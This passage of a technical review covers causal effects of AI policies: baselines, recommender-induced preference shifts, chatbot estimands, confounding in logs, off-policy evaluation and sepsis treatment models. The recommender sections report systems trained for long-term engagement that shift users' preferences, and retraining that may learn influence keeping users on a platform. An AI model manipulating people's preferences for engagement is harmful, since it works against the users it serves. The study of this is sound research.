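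They also describe a problem that affects both inaction baselines. In a chaotic environment, small actions change so much that almost everything the agent does appears to have a large impact. A person's life can be chaotic in this way, since a message that delays someone by two minutes may change which bus they catch and whom they meet. Comparing average moods across many people is therefore more useful than comparing every detail of two possible lives.

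For the evening app, the stepwise baseline gives the effect of tonight's message, and the inaction baseline gives the effect of the whole policy. The two effects can have opposite signs. Suppose a person's mood would average 6 out of 10 without the app. After weeks of nightly messages, the person relies on them, and their mood is 5.5 on evenings with a message and 4.5 on evenings without one. Each message now raises their mood by a point, but the policy has lowered it by half a point, so adding up the effects of single messages would not give the effect of the policy.

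### Preferences with and without a recommender

A policy's effect on what people want also needs a baseline. In their 2024 paper on influenceable rewards, Carroll and colleagues use the "natural reward evolution", which is how a person's standards would develop if the system always did nothing. A policy influences the person if it changes the probabilities of the paths their standards could take from this baseline. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that "doing nothing" can be hard to define in practice, and recommend extra caution where it is.

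The earlier paper *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to recommender systems, which choose the videos, articles or products that users see. It considers comparing users' preferences with their initial ones. Because people's tastes also change without a recommender, it proposes a second comparison, with "natural preference shifts". Ideally, these are the changes that would occur if users could see all the available content and choose freely from it. No users have that access, so the paper substitutes the changes that occur under a recommender that shows random items.

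To measure the difference, it takes the items a user chooses under a policy π and values each of them twice:

D = Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ^π − xₜ · uₜ^base]

Here xₜ is the item the user chooses at step t, uₜ^π represents their preferences at that time under the policy, and uₜ^base represents the preferences they would have had under the baseline. The product x · u is the item's value to someone with preferences u. D is large if users like what they choose but would not have liked it without the policy's influence. A large D is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove harm, since it could also come from a recommender that helped someone learn to enjoy opera.

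Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. A recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement scored 7.49 on engagement, compared with 5.71 for one that considered only the next choice. But when the same choices were scored by users' natural preferences, the long-term recommender got −1.09 and the short-term one 2.01. They then trained a long-term recommender to satisfy users' initial and natural preferences as well as their current ones. It scored 4.57 by natural preferences but only 5.28 on engagement, about 30 percent lower than the first long-term recommender.

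The main objection is that the comparison path must be modelled, because nobody can observe the same user both with and without the recommender. The method learns how preferences change from past choices, and it has to assume how preferences lead to choices. Carroll and colleagues could check the learned model's estimates against the truth in simulation, but this isn't possible with real users, whose true preferences can't be observed. In the simulation, the long-term recommender scored −1.09 by natural preferences, but the learned model estimated 2.05. The model was therefore wrong about whether users would naturally have liked the items, though it still correctly ranked this recommender below the one with the broader objective on the total of the three scores.

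A company could avoid some of this modelling by randomly assigning some users to the random recommender and observing what they choose. However, this would measure the effect compared with random recommendations, not compared with having no recommender. It would also miss any changes in users' tastes caused by earlier policies. If a previous recommender has already pushed someone towards extreme content, both paths start from there. Carroll and colleagues suggest inferring what the user's preferences were when they first joined and simulating both paths from that point, but this requires more modelling.

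### Six effects of a conversation

Even with a clear baseline, the "effect" of a chatbot can mean several things, because the chatbot makes many decisions in one conversation and each depends partly on what the user has said. *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) distinguishes several estimands, or quantities that researchers might want to estimate. The table lists the main six and shows whether randomly assigning people to different chatbots is enough to identify each one.

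| Estimand | What it compares | Does random assignment identify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | Being assigned to one condition or another | Yes |
| Opening message | One first message or another | Only if the researcher randomises that message |
| Policy | Using one chatbot or another throughout | Yes, if each chatbot's policy stays fixed |
| Single message | One reply or another after the same exchange | No |
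| Feature | More or less of some quality, such as rudeness | No |
| Whole conversation | One complete conversation or another | No |

Assignment and policy are often the same thing in practice. They differ when a condition includes something besides the chatbot's policy, such as a special introduction to the study.

Fresh and Shin illustrate the other distinctions with an imagined study of whether civil conversation affects people's attitudes to democratic institutions. The researcher randomly assigns participants to a civil chatbot or an uncivil one. A 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll both get the uncivil one. The chatbot opens both conversations the same way. The therapist soon calms things down, and that conversation becomes fairly civil. The troll replies with an insult, and his conversation gets much worse.

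Suppose half the participants are like the therapist and half are like the troll. The therapists' trust in institutions is 7 out of 10, the trolls' is 3, and no conversation changes either figure. Random assignment gives both chatbots about the same mixture of people, so average trust is about 5 in each group, and the researcher correctly concludes that the policy effect, E[Y(π) − Y(π')], is zero. But among people who talked to the uncivil chatbot, trust averages 7 after civil conversations and 3 after rude ones. The researcher didn't randomize which conversations were rude, so this four-point difference doesn't measure the effect of rudeness. It arises because the trolls had less trust to begin with and also made their conversations rude.

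Estimating the effect of a single message has a similar problem. A researcher has to compare different replies after the same exchange. If the chatbot's reply depends only on the transcript, comparing cases with identical transcripts would in principle be enough, but long conversations almost never repeat word for word. Some replies may also never occur after certain exchanges. If the chatbot is never rude after a long friendly conversation, its records contain no evidence of what rudeness would do there. Fresh and Shin suggest randomising the reply at chosen points in the conversation, which gives the effect of a message only at those points.

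Even this does not isolate the effect of a feature such as rudeness, because rude messages may also be more emotional or sound less expert. Another option is to use the random assignment as an instrument, something that changes how rude the conversation is without otherwise affecting the outcome. This would estimate the effect of rudeness on people like the troll, whose conversations become ruder because of the assignment. It assumes that the chatbot affects attitudes only through rudeness and not, for example, by making the conversation longer, and that the uncivil chatbot makes no one's conversation more civil. Fresh and Shin consider these assumptions demanding.

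A company deciding which chatbot to release may not need any of these finer effects. The policy effect already includes the different conversations that therapists and trolls would have with each chatbot, if the people in the study resemble its future users. The policy effect does not show which part of the chatbot's behaviour was responsible for it.

### Fixed policies and learning algorithms

The policy effect also requires that the policy not change in response to other people's conversations. Fresh and Shin give the example of a chatbot that learns which arguments work on people who distrust elections and uses them in later conversations. The five-hundredth participant then talks to a different policy from the first, even if both were in the same condition, so the study's result is no longer the effect of any one fixed policy.

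It can still be an estimate of the effect of using the learning algorithm, which is a rule for turning the data collected so far into a policy. Suppose the evening app flips a coin each evening for its first month, learns to send a message on every low evening, and does so for two more months. Using the long-run figures from the table, its effect compared with silence is about 7 points in the first month and 11 points in each of the next two. The average over the three months is about 10 points, which is not the effect of either policy. A longer trial would give an average closer to 11, because the app would spend a smaller share of the time learning.

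Learning also changes how much evidence a trial provides. If an app learns from all thousand of its users together, the trial contains only one run of the algorithm. A few unusual early users might have led it to a different policy. To measure how much results vary between runs, researchers would need several separate groups, each with its own copy of the algorithm.

Researchers can measure the effect of a fixed policy by stopping the learning and testing the current version, but this leaves out any effect of continued learning. Carroll and colleagues discuss recommenders that choose whichever item has the highest predicted value on a long-term measure, such as whether the user will still be on the platform months later. Each version may look short-sighted because it does not plan a sequence of recommendations. But if the company repeatedly retrains the recommender on data from its own use,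 each round improves the policy much as reinforcement learning does. With accurate enough predictions, retraining would eventually produce the best policy for the long-term measure, including any influence on users that helps keep them on the platform. Carroll and colleagues caution that real predictions are noisy, users and content change, and companies often filter or reorder the recommendations. How much these complications limit the influence is an open question that testing one frozen version would not answer.

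## Theory: how confounding arises when a machine makes the choices

After choosing a baseline, an analyst must estimate the effect from records of what the policy did. When people make the decisions, hidden confounders are a familiar problem. A doctor may prescribe a stronger drug because a patient looks frail, and never write that down. A learned policy seems to avoid this problem because it computes each action from stored inputs, sometimes with a random number. A company that keeps the policy's logs should therefore have a complete list of what influenced each choice.

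### The argument that nothing is hidden

*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) sets out this argument formally. If an analyst holds fixed every direct cause of an action, the outcomes observed after the action have the same probabilities as they would if someone had intervened to set it. An agent that learns from its own trials meets this condition because it has access to everything its actions depended on. In the paper's sports example, an injury affects both whether a player shoots and whether the shot scores. The player knows about the injury and can allow for it when learning from experience, but a coach who does not know about it may misjudge how much shooting helps.

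An analyst can remove confounding from many influences that the app has no data on. Suppose that an argument with a friend lowers both tonight's mood rating and tomorrow's mood, and that the app is more likely to send a message when the rating is low. The argument can affect the app's decision only through the rating. Among evenings with the same rating, an argument is therefore equally likely whether or not the app sent a message. The analyst can adjust for the rating without knowing about the argument, as long as the app sometimes sends a message at that rating and sometimes doesn't.

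This reasoning is correct, but it depends on what the analyst holds fixed as well as on how the machine works. Bareinboim and colleagues define "no unmeasured confounder" by two requirements. The history the analyst uses must contain every recorded variable that influenced the action, and anything else that influenced it must be independent noise. In one of their examples, doctors choose treatments for alcohol dependence according to the patient's condition. The requirements hold if the analyst evaluates new policies that also use the patient's condition. With the same doctors and patients, they fail if the analyst evaluates policies that take no inputs, because the analysis then leaves out the condition.

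### Hard weeks and ordinary weeks

To see how much an omitted input can matter, suppose the app makes one decision a week and half of all weeks are hard. The app has access to the person's work calendar and sends a message with probability 0.8 in a hard week and 0.2 in an ordinary one. The table shows the expected results over 1,000 weeks.

| | Weeks with a message | Good mood follows | Weeks without a message | Good mood follows |
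|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| Ordinary | 100 | 75 (75%) | 400 | 280 (70%) |
| All | 500 | 235 (47%) | 500 | 310 (62%) |

Messages increase the share of weeks that end in a good mood by 10 points in hard weeks and 5 in ordinary ones. An analyst without the calendar sees only the bottom row, where messages seem to reduce that share by 15 points. The weeks with a message were mostly hard, and only 38 percent of them would have ended in a good mood if the app had sent nothing. The messages raised that figure to 47 percent, which is still lower than the 62 percent for weeks without a message, because those weeks were mostly ordinary.

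A reversal of this kind is called Simpson's paradox, and it also occurs in real data. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) cites a comparison of two kidney stone treatments. Overall, open surgery succeeded in 78 percent of cases and a less invasive procedure in 83 percent. But surgery did better for both small stones (93 percent against 87) and large ones (73 percent against 69). Doctors had given the less invasive procedure more often to patients with small stones, who were likely to do well anyway.

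An analyst who knows the propensities, the probabilities with which the app chose each action, can correct the comparison by weighting. Each week counts in inverse proportion to the probability of the action that the app took:

Always send: (160/0.8 + 75/0.2) / 1,000 = 57.5%

Never send: (30/0.2 + 280/0.8) / 1,000 = 50%

An ordinary week with a message counts five times, because it also represents the four ordinary weeks in which the app sent no message. The estimated effect is now a gain of 7.5 points, the correct average of 10 and 5.

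Bottou and colleagues tested this kind of weighting on Bing, Microsoft's search engine. They randomly varied the score an ad needed to appear above the search results. They collected data on 22 million result pages over five weeks and used them to estimate what would have happened if the required score had been about 18 percent lower. Over the same period, a separate share of the traffic ran with the lower requirement, and its ad count, click count and revenue closely matched the estimates. So the argument that a machine's choices introduce no hidden confounding can hold in practice, at least when the machine randomises with known probabilities and the analyst uses them.

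### Noise and confounding

If the app flipped a coin each week, hard weeks would only add noise, and the raw comparison would average 57.5 percent against 50 percent. With 1,000 weeks, the standard error of the estimated effect would be about 3.1 points, and adjusting for which weeks were hard would reduce it only to 2.9. With 100,000 weeks, it would be about 0.3 points. In the original example, more data would also reduce the noise, but the estimate would converge to a harm of 15 points.

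An outside influence causes confounding only if it is still connected to both the action and the outcome after the analyst adjusts for the recorded variables. A good dinner on Thursday is noise if it affects nothing the app uses. The argument with a friend stops being a confounder once the analyst adjusts for the mood rating. But if the app used a rating from 1 to 10 and the analyst's file records only "low" or "fair", the argument can still be a confounder. Within the "low" group, the app may have sent more messages to people who entered 1 than to people who entered 4, and an argument makes a rating of 1 more likely.

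### Inputs that the analyst leaves out

Companies often discard information that their own systems used. In *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems*, Merkov, Rohde and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary engineering practices create confounding even though a recommender's operators can know everything that led to a recommendation. They demonstrate this by simulating a team that changes its mind about a feature (an input to the model).

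The simulated system has two features, x₁ and x₂, each with five possible values, and ten possible recommendations. The simulations use 400,000 samples. Each day's policy uses a model trained on the previous day's log to pick the recommendation with the highest predicted chance of a click, apart from some random exploration.

| Day | Features the policy uses | Training data | Is the model confounded? |
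|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None (random choice) | None | No model yet |
| 1 | x₁ | Day 0 | No |
| 2 | x₁ and x₂ | Day 1 | No |
| 3 | x₁ | Day 2 | Yes |
| 4 and 5 | x₁ | The previous day | No |

The team drops x₂ after Day 2 because it is not worth the engineering effort. The team then repeats the training procedure that worked for Day 1, but this time the model is wrong. The Day 3 policy chooses the wrong recommendation for some users, and the click rate falls. The rate recovers on Day 4 because x₂ did not influence the choices in Day 3's log.

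The reason is visible in two formulas. The chance of a click c when the system sets the recommendation to a is

P(c | do(a), x₁) = Σ P(c | a, x₁, x₂) · P(x₂ | x₁)

where the sum runs over the values of x₂. A model that omits x₂ instead learns

P(c | a, x₁) = Σ P(c | a, x₁, x₂) · P(x₂ | x₁, a)

They differ only in the last term. On Days 0 and 1, x₂ affected clicks but not recommendations, so the two terms were equal and the team could safely ignore x₂. On Day 2, the users who received a given recommendation had an unusual mix of x₂ values. Similarly, hard weeks make up half of all weeks but 80 percent of the weeks with a message.

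This case limits the argument about agents that learn from their own experience. The team used only its own system's logs, but the new model had fewer inputs than the policy that had made the choices, so it lacked information that may have influenced them.

Waiting a day solved the problem in this simulation, but it does not always work. Merkov and colleagues also simulate an A/B test that randomly divides users between version A, which uses only x₁, and version B, which uses both features. If both versions train on a combined log, version B's choices confound version A's model for as long as the test runs. Training each version on its own log removes the confounding but leaves each with less data. Another remedy is to keep x₂ in the model and average over it using the formula for P(c | do(a), x₁), but Merkov and colleagues expect practitioners to dislike this because it means fitting a larger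 model. Their simulations show that the mechanism works as described, but do not measure how often it occurs in real systems or how much it reduces clicks.

Real data from Bing show a similar pattern. Bottou and colleagues compared 2,000 result pages whose top ad had a low predicted click rate with 2,000 whose top ad had a high one. Users clicked on the second ad on 6.2 percent of pages in the first group and 7.5 percent in the second, as if a popular ad helped the one below it. The difference reversed when they also split the pages by the second ad's predicted click rate. Where that rate was low, users clicked on the second ad on 5.1 percent of pages in the first group and 4.8 percent in the second. Where it was high, the figures were 18.1 and 15.6 percent. The likely explanation is that people who intend to buy something click more on every ad, and their searches also lead the system to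 predict more clicks. Bottou and colleagues warn that other unknown confounders could reverse the conclusion again.

### Propensities estimated without the right inputs

Weighting does not help if the propensities are wrong. An analyst without the calendar might estimate them from the app's overall behaviour. The app sent a message in half of all weeks, so every week would get the same weight, and the result would again be 47 percent against 62 percent.

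*Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding* (Jeunen and London, 2023) shows that standard checks miss this mistake. One check compares the propensities with how often each action occurs in the data. It passes automatically if the analyst calculated the propensities from those same frequencies. Another checks that the weights average 1. To evaluate a policy of always sending a message, the analyst gives the 500 weeks with a message a weight of 2 and the other weeks a weight of 0, so the weights average 1. The correct weights, 1.25 for 400 of the weeks with a message and 5 for the other 100, also average 1.

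Their simulation with two million samples shows how this can lead to the wrong choice of policy. One item satisfies 70 percent of all users, and another satisfies everyone in a niche group and nobody else. The logging policy, which produced the data, usually shows each group the item that suits it better. If the groups are the same size and the policy makes the wrong choice 10 percent of the time, the niche item satisfies 90 percent of the users who see it. It would satisfy only 50 percent if everyone saw it. The weighted estimate therefore favours the niche item. It identifies the better item only when the logging policy's choices are close enough to random.

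Researchers often face this problem when they test a new recommender on feedback that an older one collected. *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (2021) treats the older recommender as the confounder, because it influenced which items people interacted with, which makes users' true preferences hard to identify. The paper proposes an evaluation method to correct for this. Jeunen and London object that the method estimates propensities as if they did not depend on the user or the context, which is unlikely to be true of a personalised system.

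### Several models with different inputs

An analyst can have every input to the model under study and still miss some of the causes of the action. Merkov and colleagues describe an online shop that wants to choose the recommendation most likely to lead to a sale. One team's model predicts whether the user will click, and another team's model predicts whether a user who clicks will buy. The system multiplies the two predictions and shows the item with the highest product. If the teams use different features, the choice depends on both sets, so each model omits features that influenced the choice. Both models can then be confounded, even though each looks sound by itself.

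One statistical reason to use different features is that only users who clicked provide data for the sales model, so it has far fewer cases, and a simpler model would be less noisy. Merkov and colleagues recommend first fitting one model with all the features. If the live system has to keep its parts separate, the team can then use the full model to search for the best policy that does so.

The evening app would have the same problem if it chose messages using two models, one that predicted whether the person would open a message and another that predicted whether reading it would improve their mood. Suppose only the second model uses mood ratings. An analyst who studies which messages people open, and adjusts only for the first model's inputs, would miss the influence of mood on the choice of message. If people in a low mood also open fewer messages, the gentle messages the app chooses for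 them will look less appealing than they are.

### Staff who override or trigger the system

In many settings, a person can change the policy's decision before it is carried out. Suppose the app recommends a message at random in half of all weeks and records a propensity of 0.5. A counsellor who phones the user each Monday adds messages in hard weeks and cancels them in ordinary ones, so messages go out in 80 percent of hard weeks and 20 percent of ordinary ones. Weighting by the recorded propensity would give the same false harm of 15 points, because 0.5 is the probability that the algorithm recommends a message, not the probability that one is sent after the counsellor's changes. The same thing would happen if the counsellor decided when to switch the app on.

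*Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers who work with an algorithm, proves that the usual records are not enough to tell whether staff are using private information in this way. It constructs two models that produce identical data on students' recorded characteristics, the advisers' actions and the outcomes, even though the advisers in only one model use information the algorithm lacks to target their help. The study therefore also uses advisers' written logs of their contacts with students. An analyst can learn from such notes that hidden information mattered, but would still have to turn the notes into variables to adjust for it.

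The analyst can also treat the algorithm's recommendation as the action, whatever the counsellor did with it. In the example the recommendations were random, so comparing weeks by recommendation is fair. This comparison estimates the effect of recommending a message to this counsellor, which may be much smaller than the effect of the message itself. Merkov and colleagues mention a similar solution in advertising, where rival bids help determine whether an ad appears. The analyst can study the effect of the company's own bid, which it controls, instead of the effect of the ad.

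The difference between a recommendation and its use also matters in medicine. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) tested a model that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In past records, the model's recommendations were associated with better outcomes than the clinicians' decisions. But clinicians who received AI advice did not make significantly better or worse decisions than clinicians who did not. The estimate from the records was therefore a poor guide to the effect of giving clinicians the advice. This does not prove that the records were confounded, since clinicians may have disregarded good advice.

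### Users who choose when to use it

Users also decide when a policy acts. Schulte and Poupart give the example of doctor visits, which correlate with illness even though making someone visit a doctor does not make them ill. People may likewise open a support chatbot on their worst evenings. If a person opens one in 80 percent of hard weeks and 20 percent of ordinary ones, and talking to it has the effects in the table, weeks with a conversation will again look 15 points worse. Even if the company logged every word, the user decided when to open the chatbot, and the causes of that decision are not in the chatbot's inputs.

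Users' reasons for starting a conversation confound some comparisons more than others. If the chatbot randomly chooses between two opening messages after the user has started a conversation, those reasons are the same on average in both groups. The company can then learn from this comparison which opening works better for the people who use the chatbot, but not whether they would have been better off without the chatbot.

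Search engines have the same gap in their records. Bottou and colleagues describe Bing's ad system as a series of functions, from the user's intention to the query, the choice of ads, the clicks and the revenue. The designers know the functions they wrote, but not how an intention becomes a query or a click, because that depends on user behavior they did not design.

### Why the Markov property does not rule out confounding

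Like the records in the warehouse example, the app's records can satisfy the Markov property and still mislead an analyst about what happens when an agent sets the action. Suppose each week is hard or ordinary regardless of the week before, and the records contain only messages and moods. Past weeks then carry no information about future ones, so the records satisfy the Markov property.

A different app could produce the same records. Suppose there are no hard weeks, the app flips a coin to decide whether to send a message, and a message actually lowers the chance of a good mood from 62 percent to 47 percent. Sending a message every week would then lead to good moods 47 percent of the time, compared with 57.5 percent in the original example.

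The warehouse's profits are a more extreme case. A hidden condition determines each day whether ordering stock is the right choice, and it also leads the manager to make the wrong choice every time. The manager profits only because of random price changes. In the records, the chance of a profit is therefore 10 percent whether the shelves are full or empty and whether or not the manager orders, so ordering appears to make no difference. A system that ignored the hidden condition and ordered only when the shelves were full would make a profit on 82 percent of days, and the opposite rule would do so on 18 percent. In the counterpart that Bareinboim and colleagues construct, the records are identical, but orders have no effect and every rule gives 10 percent.

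Data can fail a Markov test even when a comparison is unconfounded. Suppose a machine records a person's mood each week and flips a coin to decide whether to send them a message. If hard weeks tend to come in runs, the recorded moods will depend on more of the past than the last week, so they can fail the test. Comparing weeks with and without a message still gives the right average effect on that week's mood, because confounding depends on how the actions were chosen, not on how well the recorded state predicts what comes next.

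## Recorded data: evaluating a policy without running it

Developers often want to know how a new policy would perform before they try it on anyone. Off-policy evaluation estimates this from records of another policy's decisions. *Off-policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning with Latent Confounders* (Bennett, Kallus and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an app that tells people with type 1 diabetes when to inject insulin. Bad advice could harm users, so developers might first test the policy on existing records of glucose levels and injections. But the records may leave out meals and exercise, which affect both the timing of injections and the glucose levels that follow.

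The weighting in the previous section corrects for one decision at a time. For a policy that acts every evening, we have to correct for the whole sequence of decisions, and a small hidden influence on each one can build up into a large error.

### Weighting a sequence of decisions

Suppose the evening app flipped a coin every evening for 1,000 people. An analyst wants to know how they would have fared under a policy that sends a message on every low evening and none on fair ones. For each person, the analyst computes a weight:

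w = [π(A₁|H₁) / b(A₁|H₁)] × [π(A₂|H₂) / b(A₂|H₂)] × … × [π(A_T|H_T) / b(A_T|H_T)]

Here π is the policy under evaluation, b is the logging policy, and Hₜ is the person's recorded history up to the decision on evening t. In this method, called importance sampling, the analyst multiplies each person's total reward by w and averages the results over all 1,000 people.

If someone's moods over three evenings were low, fair and low, and the coin produced a message, silence and a message, the new policy would have made the same choices. Each ratio is 1/0.5 = 2, so the weight is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The person counts eight times because only one in eight such people would have received the matching sequence by chance. If the app had sent a message on the fair evening, that ratio would be zero and the person's total would get zero weight in the average. Analysts can waste less data by weighting each evening's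 reward only by the ratios up to that evening, since a later message cannot affect an earlier mood.

The weights do not require a model of how messages affect mood. The probability of any record is the product of the probabilities of the policy's actions and the person's responses. Given the same history and action, the response probabilities are the same under either policy, so they cancel and only the ratios of the action probabilities remain.

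The variance of the weighted estimate grows rapidly with the number of decisions. After seven evenings, only about 8 of the 1,000 people will have received the sequence that the new policy would have chosen, and each has a weight of 128. After 20 evenings, each person's chance of a match is about one in a million, so the estimate will almost certainly be zero. Policies that resemble the logging policy are easier to evaluate. If the new policy sent a message with probability 0.6 regardless of the person's mood, 1,000 weighted records would be about as informative as 460 unweighted ones after 20 evenings, but only about 20 after 100 evenings. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2019) reports simulations in which estimation became difficult beyond ten decisions.

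One remedy is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of people. This adds some bias but can greatly reduce the variance. However, if only one person's record matches the new policy, the estimate is just that person's outcome.

Another remedy is to weight states instead of sequences, by how much more often people would be in each state under the new policy than under the old one. This avoids the long product but assumes that the recorded state is Markov. Bruns-Smith (2022), in *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain*, points out that when a hidden trait persists over time, many methods are biased even if the logging policy ignored the trait, as it would in a randomised trial. Importance sampling over whole sequences is an exception, so an analyst studying people with lasting, unrecorded differences may have to use it even though it is noisier.

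### Combining weights with predictions

An analyst can also evaluate a policy by predicting outcomes. The analyst works backwards from the last decision, fitting a model Q̂(h,a) of the reward remaining after history h and action a, assuming that π makes all later decisions. V̂(h) is the average of these predictions over the actions that π might take. Predictions usually vary less than importance-sampling estimates, but any error in the model directly affects the result.

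A doubly robust estimator starts with the prediction and adds a weighted correction:

V̂(H₁) + Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ w₁:ₜ {Rₜ + γV̂(Hₜ₊₁) − Q̂(Hₜ,Aₜ)}

The analyst averages this quantity over people. The weight w₁:ₜ is the product of the ratios up to decision t, and the term in braces is the model's prediction error at that decision.

Suppose there is a single decision, whether to send a message, and the analyst wants to estimate the average mood if everyone received one. The model predicts 6 out of 10. The app sent messages to a random half of the people, and their mood averaged 5, so their prediction errors average −1. Each of them has a weight of 2, and everyone else has a weight of zero. The average correction across everyone is therefore −1, and the estimate falls from 6 to 5. If the model had correctly predicted 5, the errors would have averaged zero, and even incorrect weights would not have biased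 the estimate.

The estimator is "doubly robust" because it converges to the right answer if either the propensities or the outcome model is correct. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) show in *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding* that when both are slightly wrong, the bias depends on the product of their errors. For one decision, if the estimated propensity is 10% too high and the outcome model is off by 10 points, the bias is about one point.

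The correction also reduces variance when the model predicts well, because the weights multiply only the model's errors instead of the whole reward. However, the weights are still long products. Kim and colleagues derive the lowest variance that a standard estimator can achieve in large samples under their assumptions, and this minimum still includes the squared weights. For a long program whose new policy differs greatly from the old one, even the best estimator of this kind may be too noisy to use.

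### What the records must contain

The weights require the logging policy's propensities. If an algorithm randomised the decisions and the company stored its probabilities, the analyst knows the propensities exactly, so a poor outcome model cannot bias the doubly robust estimate. If people made the decisions, the analyst has to estimate the propensities from the records.

The records must also have overlap, which means that the logging policy must have had some chance of taking any action that the new policy might take after the same history. If a hospital gave antibiotics to every patient with a certain set of symptoms, its records cannot show what would have happened to those patients without antibiotics. A learned policy that always picks the action with the highest score creates the same gap, so the random exploration that a company adds for learning also makes later evaluation possible.

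Finally, each action must be independent of the person's later potential outcomes, given the recorded history. This condition, sequential ignorability, extends "no confounding given x" to a series of decisions. It holds by design when an algorithm randomises using only recorded inputs. According to Namkoong and colleagues, records of decisions by an unknown policy, such as a doctor's, almost always violate it. Doubly robust estimation does not fix this, because both the propensities and the outcome model omit any variable that was not recorded.

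### Variables missing only when the policy runs

Sometimes the records are complete but the new policy will have less information than the old decision makers had. For example, a hospital may have recorded patients' socioeconomic status, but rules against discriminatory profiling may forbid a clinical tool from using it. Kim and colleagues call such variables runtime confounders and mention similar restrictions in setting credit limits and screening child welfare cases.

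Before evaluating a new policy, analysts often delete from the records any variable the policy is forbidden to use, which biases the evaluation if the variable is a confounder. The numerator of each ratio should use only the information the new policy will have, but the denominator should use everything that influenced the old decisions.

The app described earlier sent a message in 80 percent of hard weeks and 20 percent of ordinary ones. Suppose its replacement is not allowed to read the user's work calendar. To evaluate a policy of sending a message every week, the analyst should give a weight of 1.25⁴, or about 2.4, to someone who received four messages in four hard weeks, and a weight of 5⁴, or 625, to someone who received four in four ordinary weeks. If the analyst deletes the calendar from the data, both get a weight of 2⁴, or 16, even though the second person should count 256 times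 as much as the first.

Evaluating a policy can require a variable that the policy does not need when it runs. In this example, messages help in both kinds of week, so the best policy always sends one and does not need the calendar. Kim and colleagues propose measuring how much a missing variable would improve the policy. The analyst uses half of the data to learn one policy with the variable and one without it, then uses the other half to compare their estimated values. The result can also help the analyst decide whether the variable is worth collecting, though the proposed significance test does not work if the two policies are identical.

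### The treatment of sepsis

Sepsis is the best-known medical case for these methods. Doctors treat it with antibiotics, intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), and they adjust the treatment repeatedly as the patient's condition changes. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician Learns Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) used hospital records to learn a policy for fluids and vasopressors. The policy's estimated value was higher than that of the clinicians' decisions. In a separate set of records, mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the policy's recommendations.

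The mortality comparison does not show that following the policy would save lives. Doctors tend to give higher doses to sicker patients, who are also more likely to die. If the records capture only part of what makes a patient look sick, those who received more than the recommended dose may have died more often because they were sicker, rather than because of the dose.

*Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Gottesman and colleagues, 2019) raised this problem of whether an algorithm has access to all the variables that influenced doctors' decisions. It also raised the question of how much of a large dataset is relevant to a new policy. Suppose doctors review a patient's doses every four hours for three days and choose the dose the new policy recommends 80 percent of the time. Fewer than 2 in 100 patients would receive the recommended dose at all 18 decisions.

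When doctors and families move a patient to comfort care at the end of life, doctors withdraw treatments they would otherwise have continued. Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, warn that a policy learned from records that omit this context may reproduce these withdrawals and make unsafe recommendations.

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou and colleagues, 2025), a later study published in *JAMA*, reports a learned rule for when to add vasopressin for patients already receiving norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor. The rule recommended vasopressin for more patients than doctors had given it to, and recommended starting it earlier. After adjustment for recorded differences, patients whose treatment resembled the rule's recommendations were less likely to die in hospital. Choosing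 when to start one drug leaves fewer possible treatment sequences than repeatedly setting the doses of two, so more of the records are useful for evaluating the rule. But the adjustment could not account for any unrecorded reasons doctors may have had for starting vasopressin early or holding it back.

### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

An analyst who cannot rule out hidden confounding can calculate how much it might matter. A common approach assumes a limit on how much it changes the odds of each action, meaning the probability that the action occurs divided by the probability that it does not. Suppose the recorded history implies odds of one to one for sending a message. A limit of Γ = 1.2 means that the true odds, given the hidden variable as well, lie between 1/1.2 and 1.2, so the true probability of sending the message is between about 45 and 55 percent.

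Each ratio in the weight can be wrong by a factor of up to Γ, so a weight for T decisions can be wrong by up to Γᵀ. With Γ = 1.2 and 20 decisions, this is a factor of about 38. The error gets that large only if every recorded action was very unlikely. If every action had a recorded propensity of 0.5, the limit is a factor of 1.1 per decision and about 6.7 over 20 decisions.

Namkoong and colleagues illustrate the effect of such errors with an artificial example, adapted here to the evening app. Suppose that half of all users have a supportive partner and will feel well after 20 evenings, while the other half have no partner and will not. Messages have no effect. The partner also makes it slightly more likely that the phone is charged, so messages go out on 52.3 percent of evenings for the first group and 47.7 percent for the second, a difference of less than five percentage points. Among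 people who happened to get a message every evening, 86 percent will feel well. Among those who never got one, 14 percent will. Importance sampling based on the recorded histories would converge to these two figures, giving an apparent effect of 72 percentage points, although the true figure under either policy is 50 percent.

Because errors multiply in this way, Namkoong and colleagues consider only cases where hidden confounding affects a single decision at a known point in the sequence. In an emergency department, for instance, an undiagnosed heart condition may delay the diagnosis of sepsis and the first antibiotics. They assume that a trained team then follows standard protocols based on recorded vital signs and test results.

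The method searches for the lowest policy value consistent with the data and a chosen Γ. A naive lower bound would divide every good outcome by Γ and multiply every bad one by Γ, as if the hidden variable could distort every record in the worst direction at once. The better bound also requires probabilities to add up to one, so making some outcomes more likely makes others less likely.

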